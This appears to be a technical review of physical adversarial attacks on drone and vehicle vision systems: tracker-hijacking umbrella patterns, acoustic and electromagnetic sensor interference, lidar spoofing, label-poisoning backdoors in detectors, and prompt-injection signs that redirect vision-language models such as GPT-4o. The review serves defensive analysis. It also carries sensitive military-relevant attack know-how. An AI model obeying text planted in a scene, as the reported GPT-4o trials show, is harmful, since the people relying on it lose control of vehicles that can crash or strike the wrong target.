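Real frames are not independent, because the light, background and angle hardly change in a thirtieth of a second. A pattern that works in one frame will probably work in the next. Van Lier and colleagues used only every fifteenth frame to train their detector, because neighbouring frames added almost nothing new. If the 30 frames are treated as two independent groups of 15 near-identical frames, the chance of at least one detection falls to 19 per cent. The chance of five detections in a row rises to the same figure, because the detector succeeds on either every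 frame in a group or none.

Detection failures also cluster under particular conditions. In the forest film, the detector lost the soldier when he knelt or stood partly behind a tree, and the white car's roof patch worked far better in the side street than in the car park. The chance of detection also changes during an approach, because the truck and the pattern both take up more pixels. Du and colleagues counted the share of frames in which the detector found each car, which is closer to a drone's situation than an average score. But that share doesn't show whether the detections were isolated or consecutive, and a drone may need only one unbroken run of them to lock on.

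## Attacks on target tracking and the control loop

Hiding a vehicle from the detector is much less effective once a drone has locked on to it, because some drones then stop using the detector. They steer by the tracker's bounding box, so when the box drifts, shrinks or jumps to another object, the drone moves in response.

### How a tracker finds its target again

When an operator or a detector selects a target, the tracker stores that part of the frame as a template. In each new frame, it looks for the region that best matches the template. *When Efficiency Becomes Fragility* (2026), which attacks drone trackers by altering their input images, expresses this as

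bₜ = F(z, sₜ; Θ)

Here z is the template, sₜ is the search region in frame t, Θ denotes the model's trained parameters, and bₜ is the box the tracker returns. The search region is usually a window around the previous box, and the tracker does not process the rest of the frame.

Muller, Man and colleagues (2022) write in *Physical Hijacking Attacks against Object Trackers* that Siamese trackers are a common choice because they are fast and fairly accurate. A Siamese tracker uses the same network to turn the template and the search region into grids of numbers called features. It then slides one grid over the other and scores the match at each position. Suppose two features describe each position, and the template's values are 0.9 and 0.1. If the truck's values in the new frame are 0.8 and 0.2, its score is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. A bush with values of 0.2 and 0.9 scores 0.27, but a painted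 pattern with values of 1.0 and 0.3 would score 0.93, higher than the truck.

Designers make trackers more stable by penalising boxes that suddenly move or change size. *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance* (2023), a survey, describes a team that attacked the box's shape after finding that these penalties made its position hard to shift. An error can persist because the tracker's next search window surrounds the wrong box. After a few such frames, the real target may lie outside the window, where the tracker can't find it even if the adversarial pattern has disappeared.

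Multi-object trackers take boxes from a detector and link them across frames, mostly by predicting how each object will move. *ControlLoc* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a study of self-driving cars, explains that such a tracker starts following an object only after several consecutive detections and drops it only after several consecutive misses. The paper cites earlier work which found that an attack on the detector alone would have to succeed in at least 98 per cent of 60 consecutive frames, or two seconds of video at 30 frames a second, to have a significant effect on such a system.

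### Why a wrong box moves the aircraft

A drone can follow someone at a fixed distance without measuring that distance. It stores the starting size of the tracker's bounding box around the person, then flies forward when the box shrinks and backs off when it grows. It also turns, climbs or descends to keep the box in the centre of the picture.

By the same pinhole geometry that Scaleout uses to estimate distance, an object of height H at distance d appears f × H ÷ d pixels high, where f is the focal length. Suppose that the drone started at distance d₀ and that the tracker now reports only a fraction s of the object's true height. The drone stops approaching when the reported height equals the original one:

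s × f × H ÷ d = f × H ÷ d₀, so d = s × d₀

With s = 0.5, a drone that should stay 10 metres away settles at 5 metres.

The fraction here refers to the box's height or width. If the box loses half its area, its height falls only to about 71 per cent of the original (the square root of one half), and the drone settles at 7.1 metres. The paper on FlyTrap, the best-documented attack of this kind, defines the shrink rate as a ratio of areas but derives the distance from lengths. Its statement that a rate of 0.5 halves the distance is therefore true only if the rate is a ratio of lengths.

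Each movement of the drone changes the next frame, forming a closed loop. Normally the loop corrects mistakes: if the drone gets too close, the target's bounding box grows and the drone retreats. Under attack, the same correction moves the drone closer. The drone stops at the new distance if s stays constant, but continues to approach if s keeps falling as it gets closer.

### The FlyTrap umbrella

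Working at the University of California, Irvine, Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025) turned this into a physical attack in *FlyTrap*, which they presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2026. The person the drone is following opens an umbrella printed with a pattern and points it at the camera. The tracker's box shrinks onto part of the pattern, so the drone flies closer, as if the person had walked away.

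The team computed the patterns much as other researchers compute patches against detectors, but optimized them to produce a small box in the middle of the umbrella. They also optimized for high confidence, since a flight controller may ignore an uncertain box. A "progressive" version of the attack simulates the approach by rendering the umbrella at a series of shrinking distances and searching for one pattern that works at all of them.

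The progressive version is needed to draw the drone in very close. Before the attack, the box encloses a person, say 1.7 metres tall. Afterwards it encloses a smaller part of the umbrella, and the drone stops where that part looks as tall as the person did at the start. For the drone to come from 12 metres to half a metre, the box has to shrink to a region about 7 centimetres high. The plain pattern for one tracker resembles a small standing person, and the box stays on that figure however close the camera comes. The progressive pattern is nested, so finer detail appears as the camera approaches and the box can keep shrinking.

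Xie and colleagues first tested the patterns by inserting them into recorded video. They used four trackers: three versions of SiamRPN, a Siamese tracker, and MixFormer, a newer transformer-based one. A frame counted as a success if the tracker's box was small enough, had a high enough confidence score and lay entirely inside the umbrella. They averaged the results over strict and lenient thresholds. The progressive patterns scored 53.6 per cent, the plain ones 33.9 per cent, and an umbrella bearing a photograph of the person 36.0 per cent. The photograph did slightly better than the progressive pattern on one of the four trackers. That advantage disappeared with unfamiliar people in unfamiliar places, where the photograph scored 12.6 per cent and the progressive patterns 34.0 per cent.

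### Trials with real umbrellas

The team then had umbrellas printed and tested them against its own drone and three commercial models. The table converts the published success rates into numbers of trials.

| Drone and tracker | Pattern | Starting distance | Trials | Ended within 9 m | Within 6 m | Within 0.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team's drone, MixFormer | Plain | 6–12 m | 7 | 7 | 7 | 0 |
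| Team's drone, MixFormer | Progressive | 6–12 m | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Team's drone, SiamRPN-ResNet | Plain | 6–12 m | 7 | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Team's drone, SiamRPN-ResNet | Progressive | 6–12 m | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Team's drone, SiamRPN-AlexNet | Plain | 6–12 m | 7 | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Team's drone, SiamRPN-MobileNet | Plain | 6–12 m | 7 | 7 | 6 | 0 |
| DJI Mini 4 Pro | Plain, from MixFormer | 12 m | 10 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
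| DJI Neo | Plain, from MixFormer | About 2 m | 10 | Not applicable | Not applicable | 6 |
| HoverAir X1 | Plain, from MixFormer | About 2 m | 10 | Not applicable | Not applicable | 8 |

A net gun has a range of nine metres, and a known attack that shines light into a drone's cameras has a range of six. The team counted a distance of half a metre as a crash because a person that close can hit the drone with the umbrella.

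The first six rows are white-box trials, and the "100% success" in the paper's summary comes from them. The drone did not fly in these trials; an experimenter carried it forward along the ground until the box regained its original size. The trials also used the same location and person as the training videos. Some trials started within nine metres, so they met the capture criterion before the umbrella opened. The half-metre results are more informative, because every trial started at least six metres away and only the progressive patterns succeeded. They confirm that the box shrinks as the geometry predicts, but they don't test the effects of vibration, momentum and a changing angle on a moving aircraft.

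The researchers tested the commercial drones in flight, without access to their software. A recording of the Mini 4 Pro's control screen shows DJI's tracking box shrinking onto a small part of the umbrella while the drone flew forward at 5 metres a second and descended at 2.5 metres a second. In separate demonstrations, the team caught a Mini 4 Pro with a net gun and knocked down a HoverAir with the umbrella. UC Irvine (2026) said the team had reported the weakness to both manufacturers. The university also claims that the attack works in a variety of weather, but the paper gives no separate results for different weather conditions.

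With ten flights per drone, six successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 26 and 88 per cent. Xie and colleagues suspect that the Neo and HoverAir crashed more often because they lack checks that the Mini 4 Pro has, but the starting distances may be enough to explain the difference. To bring the drone within half a metre, the box has to shrink to a quarter of its original height if the drone starts two metres away, and to a twenty-fourth if it starts 12 metres away.

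### Which pattern transferred, and why

The only printed umbrella that worked on the commercial drones carried the plain pattern with a small human figure, computed against MixFormer. This fits the earlier video tests, in which the plain patterns scored 13.1 per cent on average against trackers for which they had not been computed, and the progressive ones 4.0 per cent. The successful pattern had the highest average, 18.2 per cent. An attacker without access to the model's internals therefore loses most of the progressive effect.

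Xie and colleagues checked whether any umbrella would have worked. They repeated the test ten times with a black umbrella, and none of the drones reacted. An umbrella with a different print in a similar range of colours also failed. These controls make it unlikely that the attack worked merely by covering the person or through its colours. But the paper reports no flight with an ordinary photograph or drawing of a person on the umbrella. The drones may have followed the printed figure because it looked like a smaller person. If so, the umbrella acted partly as a decoy, and the computation used to design it mattered less.

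The umbrella's angle and distance from the camera also limit the attack. In simulation, the patterns worked about equally well when the umbrella pointed up to 10 degrees away from the camera, but much worse at 30 degrees. In phone videos of the printed umbrellas, the effect held up to 20 metres, and some patterns still worked at 30 or 40 metres.

### Consistency checks

A defender can compare the tracker's output with other evidence and raise an alarm when the two disagree. Xie and colleagues tested three published checks of this kind. PercepGuard looks at how the box has changed over the last ten frames and judges whether a pedestrian would produce such changes. VOGUES compares the box with that of a separate detector and checks whether the person's posture changes naturally. The table gives the share of cases in which each check raised an alarm, averaged over the four trackers:

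| Check | Normal tracking | Ordinary umbrella | FlyTrap | FlyTrap adapted to the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PercepGuard | 0.7% | Not reported | 60.7% | 2.8% |
| VOGUES | 3.7% | 66.3% | 88.8% | 52.4% |

For the adapted versions, the team included each defense's check when computing the pattern. The pattern also had to give the bounding box human proportions to get past PercepGuard. For VOGUES, it had to fool the separate detector and imitate a human posture as well. The adapted versions were less effective in most cases, by no more than about 10 percentage points.

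The attack clearly evaded PercepGuard. VOGUES raised an alarm about half the time, but an ordinary umbrella also triggered it in two out of three cases, which would make it hard to use in practice. The team had to rebuild part of VOGUES because its developers had not released one of the models.

The third check, VisionGuard, predicts the drone's own motion and looks for unexpected jumps. FlyTrap never triggered it, even at settings where normal tracking triggered it. That result comes from one simulated attack sequence of about 130 frames. The team ran the other two checks on recorded video and did not test any of the adapted patterns in flight. The umbrella that deceived the commercial drones used neither the progressive design nor the adaptation, so no single pattern in the study did everything the paper's summary describes.

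### What carries over to weapons

A reconnaissance drone that automatically follows a soldier or vehicle resembles the drones FlyTrap attacks. Drawing it closer would bring it within reach of a net or a shotgun. A strike drone is meant to hit its target anyway, and shrinking the tracker's bounding box doesn't divert the drone if the box stays on the target. To stop a strike drone, the defender needs to make the tracker lose the target or switch to something else.

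FlyTrap was also designed for shorter ranges, against consumer drones that follow people from up to about 20 metres, whereas the Hornet locks on at 300 to 500 metres. With the same camera, a pattern would have to be 15 metres across to cover as many pixels at 300 metres as a one-metre umbrella does at 20. A longer lens would reduce that size. Xie and colleagues mention police drones with a 65-times zoom that can follow a vehicle from 4.8 kilometres, so FlyTrap's 20-metre limit is due to the camera as much as the method.

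A deception that starts late has little effect on a fast aircraft. Suppose that a drone diving at 200 kilometres an hour can accelerate sideways at 10 metres per second squared, about the acceleration of gravity. If its tracker switches to another object, the furthest it can move off its original path before impact is

½ × acceleration × (distance ÷ speed)²

This gives about 16 metres if the switch happens 100 metres out, 4 metres at 50 metres and 65 centimetres at 20 metres. At FlyTrap's usual range, the drone would still hit the truck. The attacker therefore needs the pattern to work early in the dive, when it covers the fewest pixels.

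Making a drone lose its lock may achieve even less. A drone that holds its last course will still hit a parked truck, though a moving truck can brake or turn. Xie and colleagues also consider lost tracking a temporary setback, because an operator can select the target again. Reselecting it requires a working link and enough time.

### Evidence for lost and switched targets

Muller and colleagues provide some of the best physical evidence that an attacker can pull a tracker's box off its target. They projected patterns onto walls, signs and vehicles, and tested three Siamese trackers on the resulting video. In most trials they tried to move the box until it no longer overlapped its original position. The attack succeeded in 89 per cent of cases on average when they computed the patterns in advance, and in 80.8 per cent when they did so on the spot. It typically took between 0.3 and 3 seconds,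 which would fit within the Hornet's final dive.

These averages come from only 5 to 11 trials for each tracker used to compute patterns on the spot. Some published percentages don't match the stated numbers of attacks, such as a success rate of 88.3 per cent for a group of six. The street trials took place at night, and Muller and colleagues acknowledge that daylight would require a much more powerful projector and that open fields offer few surfaces to project onto. The patterns covered 62 per cent of the camera's picture on average, far more than a truck does at lock-on range. None of the trials used the trackers' output to steer a vehicle.

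Ma and colleagues attacked a multi-object tracker using a monitor mounted on the back of a real car. For four or five frames, the screen showed a pattern that erased the car's true bounding box and created a false one slightly to the side. The tracker linked the false box to the same car and estimated that the car was moving sideways. After the pattern disappeared, the tracker kept following this false path for dozens of frames. The physical attack succeeded in 79 per cent of trials on average when the attacker had full knowledge of the detector.

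That method suits an ambush on an unmanned ground vehicle better than the defence of a truck against a drone. In a driving simulator, it caused unnecessary emergency stops in 96.3 per cent of runs and collisions in 72.5 per cent. It also needs a powered screen. Ma and colleagues found that a static print could not produce the required sequence, and paint has the same limitation.

There is even less evidence that a visible pattern can make a tracker switch to another object. In *Banshee*, Li, Brewington and colleagues (2026) compare five earlier attacks on tracking and list the three that use patches as causing loss or shrinking. The only one they list as causing a switch relies on a person walking along a computed path. Their own attack, which disturbs the camera mount with sound and needs no pattern, made the tracker switch in 75 per cent of simulated trials. In *Few-Shot Backdoor Attacks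 on Visual Object Tracking* (2022), a printed trigger led a tracker to the wrong object in one of two videos, but the researchers had first tampered with the model.

None of these experiments shows a fixed, painted pattern making an unaltered tracker on a diving drone abandon its target. They also mostly test neural trackers. A brighter or faster object next to the truck might draw away a simpler contrast tracker like the Molniya's without any computed pattern, but this is an inference from the tracker's design and still needs testing.

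## Interference with cameras, other sensors and visual navigation

An attacker can also interfere with the sensors, corrupting the image before it reaches the detector or tracker. Light, sound and radio waves can all do this, but they require more equipment than painting does, and in most published tests the equipment was very close to the camera.

### Light

A pixel can collect only a limited amount of light. Above that limit, its output stays at the maximum regardless of the scene, and reflections inside the lens spread the glare across the picture. A camera with automatic exposure then darkens everything else. An attacker can therefore blind a drone with a strong lamp or laser without knowing anything about its software.

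Aiming the laser is harder, because the attacker has to keep the beam on the lens of a diving aircraft. A beam that widens by one milliradian is 30 centimetres across at 300 metres, the near end of the Hornet's usual lock-on range. A laser close to the target is easiest to aim, because the drone flies almost straight at it and barely moves across the sky. But the glare marks where the target is, and a tracker that follows bright shapes might steer the drone towards it.

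To deceive the model rather than just blind the camera, an attacker has to use light to add false information of their choosing to the picture. Muller and colleagues did this by projecting patterns that moved a tracker's bounding box off its target. Another method exploits the rolling shutter found in many small cameras, which exposes the rows of the picture one after another. A flickering laser hits only some of the rows and leaves stripes whose position depends on the timing, so the attacker needs to know how fast the camera reads its rows. The earlier light attack cited in the FlyTrap paper had a range of only six metres.

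### Sound and the stabilised camera

Many drones carry the camera on a gimbal, a motorised mount that keeps the picture steady. The gimbal relies on a gyroscope, a chip that measures rotation from the movement of a tiny vibrating mass. Sound at the mass's natural frequency shakes it, so the chip registers a rotation that isn't happening and the gimbal turns the camera to compensate.

The sound is far too fast for the motors to follow, but the gimbal's software reads the gyroscope only at intervals, typically tens to hundreds of times a second. This makes a fast vibration look like a slow one:

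apparent frequency = sound frequency − n × sampling rate

Here n is the whole number that brings the result closest to zero. If the software took 1,000 readings a second, a tone of 20,001 hertz would look like a swing back and forth once a second, because each reading would fall slightly later in the wave's cycle. Such a swing would normally return the camera to where it started. In Banshee, Li and colleagues watched the gimbal's movement and inverted the sound wave whenever the camera began to swing back, so the camera kept turning mostly in one direction.

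Turning the camera shifts everything in the picture. The tracker looks for its target near its last position in the picture, where a second person or vehicle one to three metres from the first may now appear instead. The attacker's computer runs a stand-in for the drone's tracker, predicts where both objects will appear, and searches for the camera movement most likely to put the tracking box on the wrong one. It revises this plan four times a second. The attacker has to measure an identical gimbal beforehand and, during the attack, know the camera's direction and the positions of the drone and both objects. Li and colleagues also assume that nothing else is nearby that the tracker could follow.

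The simulation tested the attack on five trackers, using gimbal data from two commercial drones. The tracker switched targets in 75 per cent of trials and lost the target in another 18.6 per cent, for a total of 93.6 per cent. The higher figure of 98.3 per cent comes from an April 2026 poster by Li, Brewington and colleagues, *Target Switch Attacks on Gimbal-Stabilized Visual Tracking Systems via Acoustic Injection*, although the poster's text gives 96.1 per cent. The final paper has replaced both numbers.

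More advanced trackers were no more resistant to the attack. DaSiamRPN, which was designed to ignore similar-looking objects, switched to the wrong object in more than 90 per cent of trials on both gimbals. Li and colleagues suggest that a tracker good at recognising objects locks onto the wrong one instead of drifting into the background. Doubling the frame rate to 60 frames a second made the attack less effective because the picture shifted less between frames.

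The physical tests used a real commercial drone, and the table converts the published percentages into trials:

| Test | Source of the sound | Trials | Switched target | Switched or lost target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone on a bench | Vibrating disc attached to the gimbal | 50 | 39 | 49 |
| Drone on a bench | Speaker about 10 cm below the gimbal | 50 | 42 | 48 |
| Drone hovering at about 5 m | Vibrating disc attached to the gimbal | 10 | 6 | 8 |

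Li and colleagues report an overall success rate of 95.5 per cent, but 100 of the 110 trials took place on the bench. The rate in the ten flight trials was 80 per cent, and for those the team had fixed the disc, a motion sensor and a small computer to the aircraft. An enemy would have to attach the same equipment before take-off. No trial tested a separate speaker against a flying drone.

The speaker produced about 110 decibels at the gimbal. Sound loses 20 decibels each time the distance grows tenfold, so the level an attacker would need, measured 10 centimetres from the source, is

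110 + 20 × log₁₀(distance ÷ 0.1 m)

This gives 144 decibels for a drone 5 metres away and 170 for one 100 metres away, which is a million times the acoustic power of the bench test. Air also absorbs high-pitched sound, so the real requirement is higher. Li and colleagues note that earlier sound attacks on motion sensors worked at distances between 10 centimetres and 7.6 metres. They suggest that long-range ultrasonic emitters, or lasers that make the sensor vibrate, could extend the range beyond 100 metres, but they didn't test either.

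A camera bolted to the airframe has no gimbal for sound to disrupt, but sound can still affect the gyroscopes that keep the aircraft level. A 2015 study showed this with a drone's flight controller. This threatens the drone's stability more than its choice of target.

### Electromagnetic interference

The cable between an image sensor and the computer can act as an antenna. A radio signal at a suitable frequency induces a voltage in it and corrupts the pixel data. Some pixels get the wrong brightness, and whole rows may go missing. Missing rows also disturb the colours, because each pixel in a typical sensor records only red, green or blue, in a pattern that alternates from row to row, and the software fills in the other two from neighbouring pixels. The software then applies the wrong pattern to the rows after the gap, which produces a strip of false colour across the picture.

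In *GlitchHiker* (2023), Jiang, Ji and colleagues attacked eight off-the-shelf camera systems in their original housings and found that a single such strip could hide, create or alter an object in a detector's output. In *Rainbow Artifacts from Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors* (2025), Zhang, Wang and colleagues produced rainbow-like colours that also caused serious detection errors. Neither team needed to touch the camera, but the range in *GlitchHiker* was at most 30 centimetres.

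Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight Detection of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors*, measured how the effect fades with lower power and greater distance. They tested a camera on a bench, connected to a Raspberry Pi, a small hobby computer. With the antenna 5 centimetres away, the coloured strips were barely visible below 2 watts. At 3 watts, no strips remained when the antenna was 20 centimetres away.

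The team explains this by the inverse-square law, under which signal strength falls with the square of the distance. If the law held over the whole range, matching the effect of 3 watts at 5 centimetres would take 3 megawatts at 50 metres with the same antenna. A directional antenna would need much less power but would have to track the drone. With that much power, the attacker might damage the drone's electronics instead, which would protect a truck as well as deceiving the drone would.

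Interference can also create a complete false image, but so far only on a different type of sensor, the CCD, which passes the charge from its pixels one after another through a long analogue circuit. In *GhostShot*, Ren, Jiang and colleagues (2025) varied the strength of their signal in step with this sequence to brighten or darken individual pixels. The frequency matters for the same reason as with the gyroscope. At an exact multiple of the camera's sampling rate, a steady signal brightens the whole frame evenly, so varying its strength produces a clean image. Other frequencies add stripes to the image.

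The method worked on all 15 commercial CCD cameras tested, and vision software detected road objects and fires that did not exist. An attacker must know the camera model, and preferably own one, to find the right frequency. Cheap drones are also poor targets because most consumer cameras use less expensive CMOS sensors, on which the published attacks produce noise and strips.

A camera may be able to detect the interference. Many image sensors have a few columns of shielded pixels, which the camera uses to calibrate black. A radio signal can change the values of these pixels even though light from the scene can't reach them. Most cameras don't give users access to the shielded pixels, so Zhang and colleagues covered ordinary ones instead and measured how widely their values varied within each frame. On four sensors, a randomly chosen attacked frame showed more variation than a randomly chosen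 normal one 98.0 to 99.6 per cent of the time. This method can detect that a drone's picture is unreliable, but it can't restore the picture.

### False depth and missing obstacles

A ground vehicle with two cameras side by side calculates depth from how far an object shifts between the two pictures:

depth = focal length in pixels × distance between cameras ÷ shift in pixels

If two cameras with a focal length of 1,000 pixels are 10 centimetres apart, a wall that shifts by 5 pixels between their pictures is 20 metres away. The calculation only works if the software finds the same point in both pictures. If the wall has vertical stripes that repeat every 20 centimetres, they are 10 pixels apart in the image at that distance. Software that matches a stripe with its neighbour may measure a shift of 15 pixels and place the wall 6.7 metres away. Good software avoids most of these mistakes by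 comparing larger areas, because the ends of the striped section match in only one position.

An attacker can produce a similar effect with light by shining a separate lamp into each lens of a stereo camera, which creates two patches of glare. If the software takes them for one object with a shift of 50 pixels between the two images, the vehicle will detect an obstacle two metres ahead and probably brake. Blinding one camera is easier but only deprives the vehicle of depth, and a cautiously designed vehicle would slow down or switch to another sensor. A strike drone that steers by a single forward camera does not calculate depth from paired images.

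An attacker can make a lidar detect a false object by firing laser pulses that imitate the lidar's own echoes. For the object to appear 20 metres away, a pulse has to arrive 133 nanoseconds after the lidar fires. An error of 10 nanoseconds moves the object by 1.5 metres. The pulse must also arrive while the lidar is measuring in the direction where the object should appear, and a convincing vehicle or wall requires many false points.

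Hiding a real object from a lidar can require less precision than creating a phantom one. Some lidars keep only one echo for each direction. If the attacker floods the receiver with stronger pulses, the sensor may record those and discard the true echo, and the software may then filter out the false points as implausible. This leaves the planner with an apparently clear path, which is usually more dangerous for the vehicle than a phantom obstacle.

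*Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems*, a survey by Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri of research up to May 2025, describes attacks on lidar and radar as extensively studied and the methods of detecting and limiting them as relatively mature. The lidar and radar studies it cites for this date from 2019 and 2020, and attackers have had time to improve since. *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025), a paper mainly about deceptive signs, cites a 2025 study by Sato and colleagues of lidar spoofing against self-driving vehicles at high speed and long distance. Research therefore now covers moving targets, though an attacker has a steadier view of a vehicle on a road than of one bouncing across a field.

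### Navigating by camera

When jamming blocks satellite navigation, a drone can estimate its position with the downward camera in two ways. Visual odometry measures how far the ground moves between frames and adds up the steps. For a camera pointing straight down,

distance moved = shift in pixels × height ÷ focal length in pixels

At a height of 100 metres and with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a shift of 20 pixels in the image means the drone has moved two metres. But errors accumulate. If the drone overestimates its height by 2 per cent, it also overestimates every movement by 2 per cent, and after 50 kilometres its estimated position is off by a kilometre. A heading error of one degree over the same distance puts the estimate almost 900 metres to the side.

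Map matching corrects this drift. The software compares features such as road junctions and field corners with a stored map, as Helsing says the HX-2 does, and finds the position that fits them best. Between successful matches, the drone has to rely on odometry or other motion sensors.

Snow makes both visual odometry and map matching harder. An even white field has few points to track from frame to frame, and snow covers the roads and field edges shown on a map made in summer. Smoke hides the ground, and its movement can also cause errors. If smoke drifting at five metres a second filled most of the picture, visual odometry could register the drift as the drone's own movement and add an error of 300 metres a minute. Fresh craters or burnt tree lines do less harm if they cover only a small area, because the drone can use other features or wait until it reaches the next recognisable area.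 With an odometry error of 2 per cent, flying ten kilometres without a match adds only 200 metres of error.

Planted patterns have the same problem on a larger scale. A camera with a 60-degree field of view covers a strip of ground about 230 metres wide from a height of 200 metres. Matching software usually looks for a position that fits most of the features, so if it finds 300 real features and 20 planted ones, it can discard the 20. The attacker would have to hide or outnumber the real features and arrange the false ones to indicate the same wrong position, over a large area beneath the drone's route, which few armies could do in secret. Smoke over a landmark is more practical, although it only delays the correction.

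These effects follow from how the methods work, and the figures are illustrative, not measured in flight. Li and colleagues considered using visual odometry to expose a false gyroscope reading, but point out that a capable attacker could deceive the camera as well. They cite a 2016 study on controlling drones through false sensor input as one reason for caution. How much a navigation error helps the defender depends on how far the drone can see. A drone that arrives 200 metres off course may still find a truck from a kilometre away, while one that is two kilometres off may never have it in view.

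### Written instructions in the scene

A vision-language model takes images and text together and answers in text, which other software can turn into commands. Researchers want to use these models on drones and robots because the models may cope with situations that nobody planned for. *CoDrone* (2025) describes a research design in which a drone uses a vision-language model to choose a manoeuvre when it has left its path or cannot avoid a collision by normal means. But because these models can read, they may treat words on a sign as part of their instructions. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

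Burbano and colleagues tested signs against OpenAI's GPT-4o and the smaller, openly available InternVL2.5. They had a language model propose short phrases, tried each one on the target model and used the results to improve the next proposal. They then searched for colours that worked across many pictures of the same kind of scene. The table shows how often the models gave the answer the attacker wanted. The pictures in the first three rows were not used to design the signs.

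| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, with sign | InternVL2.5, no sign | InternVL2.5, with sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone chooses a rooftop to land on | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| Drone looks for a particular car | 0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |
| Self-driving car chooses an action | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Small robot, sign on the obstacle | 4.3% | 87.8% | 17.4% | 54.3% |
| Small robot, sign beside the obstacle | 4.3% | 92.5% | 17.4% | 42.1% |

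GPT-4o was easier to attack than InternVL2.5, which the team attributes to its better ability to read text. InternVL2.5 made many of the same mistakes with no sign present, so the attack explains only part of its results. A sign's wording mattered more than its appearance. In the rooftop task, GPT-4o gave the wrong answer 6 per cent of the time when the sign had good colours but poor wording, 26 per cent when it had good wording but plain colours, and 73 per cent when both were good. Signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English could also work.

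In one robot trial, GPT-4o's output stated that moving forward might cause a collision, but the model still chose to proceed because a sign suggested it was safe.

Both drone tasks took place in simulation. In the most complete test, the drone always landed on the safer of two roofs until the team put a sign on the other roof, and then it landed there in 92 per cent of runs. The robot test used a real robot and printed signs, but the team scored the model's answers to photographs from the robot's camera, so the percentages from that test don't count actual crashes.

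The attacker in these tests also knew the standing instructions given to the model and could try out signs on it beforehand. *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) selects the text without querying the target model and adds a search for the best place to put it. Newer models do not necessarily solve the problem. *Devil in the Lens* (2026), a study of wearable devices, compared 12 models, including some released after GPT-4o, and found that stronger reasoning did not reliably make them more resistant. Navigation was among the tasks in which the attack succeeded most often.

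Telling the model to ignore all text would create other risks, especially for a ground vehicle. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026), which repeats the rooftop attack, also describes a driving model that followed a billboard's instruction to turn right but drove past a "Road Closed" sign. The model has to distinguish the signs that apply to it from those that don't, and it failed in both cases.

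No fielded military drone or ground vehicle is publicly known to use a vision-language model for steering or targeting decisions. The software that CSIS, Shumlianskyi and Helsing describe on the V2U, the Hornet and the HX-2 consists of detectors, trackers and terrain matching, which do not follow written instructions. Hardware is one obstacle to using vision-language models on drones. GPT-4o runs on remote servers, so a drone that lost its radio link would also lose access to the model. The tested version of InternVL2.5 has 8 billion parameters, which at 8 bits each would fill the memory of an 8-gigabyte Jetson Orin Nano. Storing them at 4 bits would halve that, so a slow onboard version is conceivable.

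Of these tests, the car search most closely resembles a possible weapon. The operator types a description, an ordinary detector finds every car in view, and the vision-language model selects the one that matches. When the team put the words "POLICE SANTA CRUZ" on a civilian sports car, the model identified it as the target patrol car. A strike drone built this way could attack a decoy because of the words written on it.

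## Tampering with training data, model files and updates

An attacker can also corrupt the model before it reaches the vehicle. To do this, the attacker must be able to influence the developer's data, software or files. Experiments have produced conflicting estimates of how much of the data the attacker has to corrupt.

### From public weights to the vehicle

Most developers build a detector by downloading a model that someone else has trained on everyday photographs and training it further on the objects they want it to find. Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues (2025) write in *AutoDetect*, a TNO study, that this practice is spreading to military applications because working without public models and datasets is very slow and sometimes impossible.

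For the military part of the training, Ukraine has built a platform called Avengers AI Labs. Livingstone (2026), in *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies*, reports that it holds more than 5 million labelled battlefield frames, mainly from Ukraine's battle-management system, DELTA. After training, a developer usually compresses the model for the drone's small computer and installs it. Different people can interfere at each step:

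| Step | Who could interfere, and with what access | What they could change |
|---|---|---|
| Public weights and software | The publisher, or an intruder in its accounts or release system | The model's numbers, or code that runs on the developer's computers |
| Battlefield footage | The opponent, by arranging what drones film; an insider or intruder with access to the database | The scene, or the stored images |
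| Labelling | Annotators, their employer, or an intruder in the labelling system | Boxes and classes |
| Retraining | The developer's staff, or a contractor or cloud provider that runs the training | The training program and the finished model |
| Compression | Whoever supplies or runs the conversion software | The numbers in the final file |
| Installation and updates | Anyone with control of the distribution server, the maintenance computer or the vehicle | The whole model file |

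False labels in shared training data can affect many companies' models. More than 100 companies use Brave1 Dataroom, another Ukrainian platform, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom*. Russia is building a similar service, and state-run Sputnik's *Russia Turns Battlefield Footage Into Fuel for Training Military AI* (2026) puts the number of participating organisations at over 40.

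Ukraine anonymises the Avengers data and releases it after a delay, and British companies must work inside a secure environment without downloading the dataset. These rules protect secrets, but they don't stop false labels from entering the dataset. Checking everything by eye is impractical at this scale. *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used* (Hale, 2026) describes a US company's plan to train models on 500,000 hours of video. One person watching for 2,000 hours a year would need 250 years to watch it all.

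### How a detector learns a backdoor

Zhao, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *CIS-BA*, tested a backdoor that an employee of an outside labelling company could plant by changing only the labels, not the images or the training program. The trigger was a person holding an umbrella overhead.

The team started with 118,287 everyday photographs from the public COCO collection. The existing labels gave the position of every person and umbrella, so a program could find the trigger without analysing the images. It selected pairs in which the sides of the person's box lay within the width of the umbrella's box, and the top of the person's box lay between the umbrella's top and bottom edges. This produced 1,779 images, or 1.5 per cent of the collection. The team deleted the labels of the people under the umbrellas in one version of the attack and changed them to "stop sign" in another.

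During training, an error on a false label counts as much as an error on a true one:

total error = error on true labels + error on false labels

The model can reduce both only by treating people under umbrellas differently from everyone else. Zhao and colleagues tested the result on nine videos of real people, filmed with a fixed phone camera. These are the results for the version with deleted labels:

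| Measure | YOLOv3 | YOLOv8 |
|---|---|---|
| Person under umbrella missed, with varied light, angle and distance | 99.7% | 98.8% |
| Person under umbrella missed, with varied positions, people and umbrellas | 95.4% | 95.9% |
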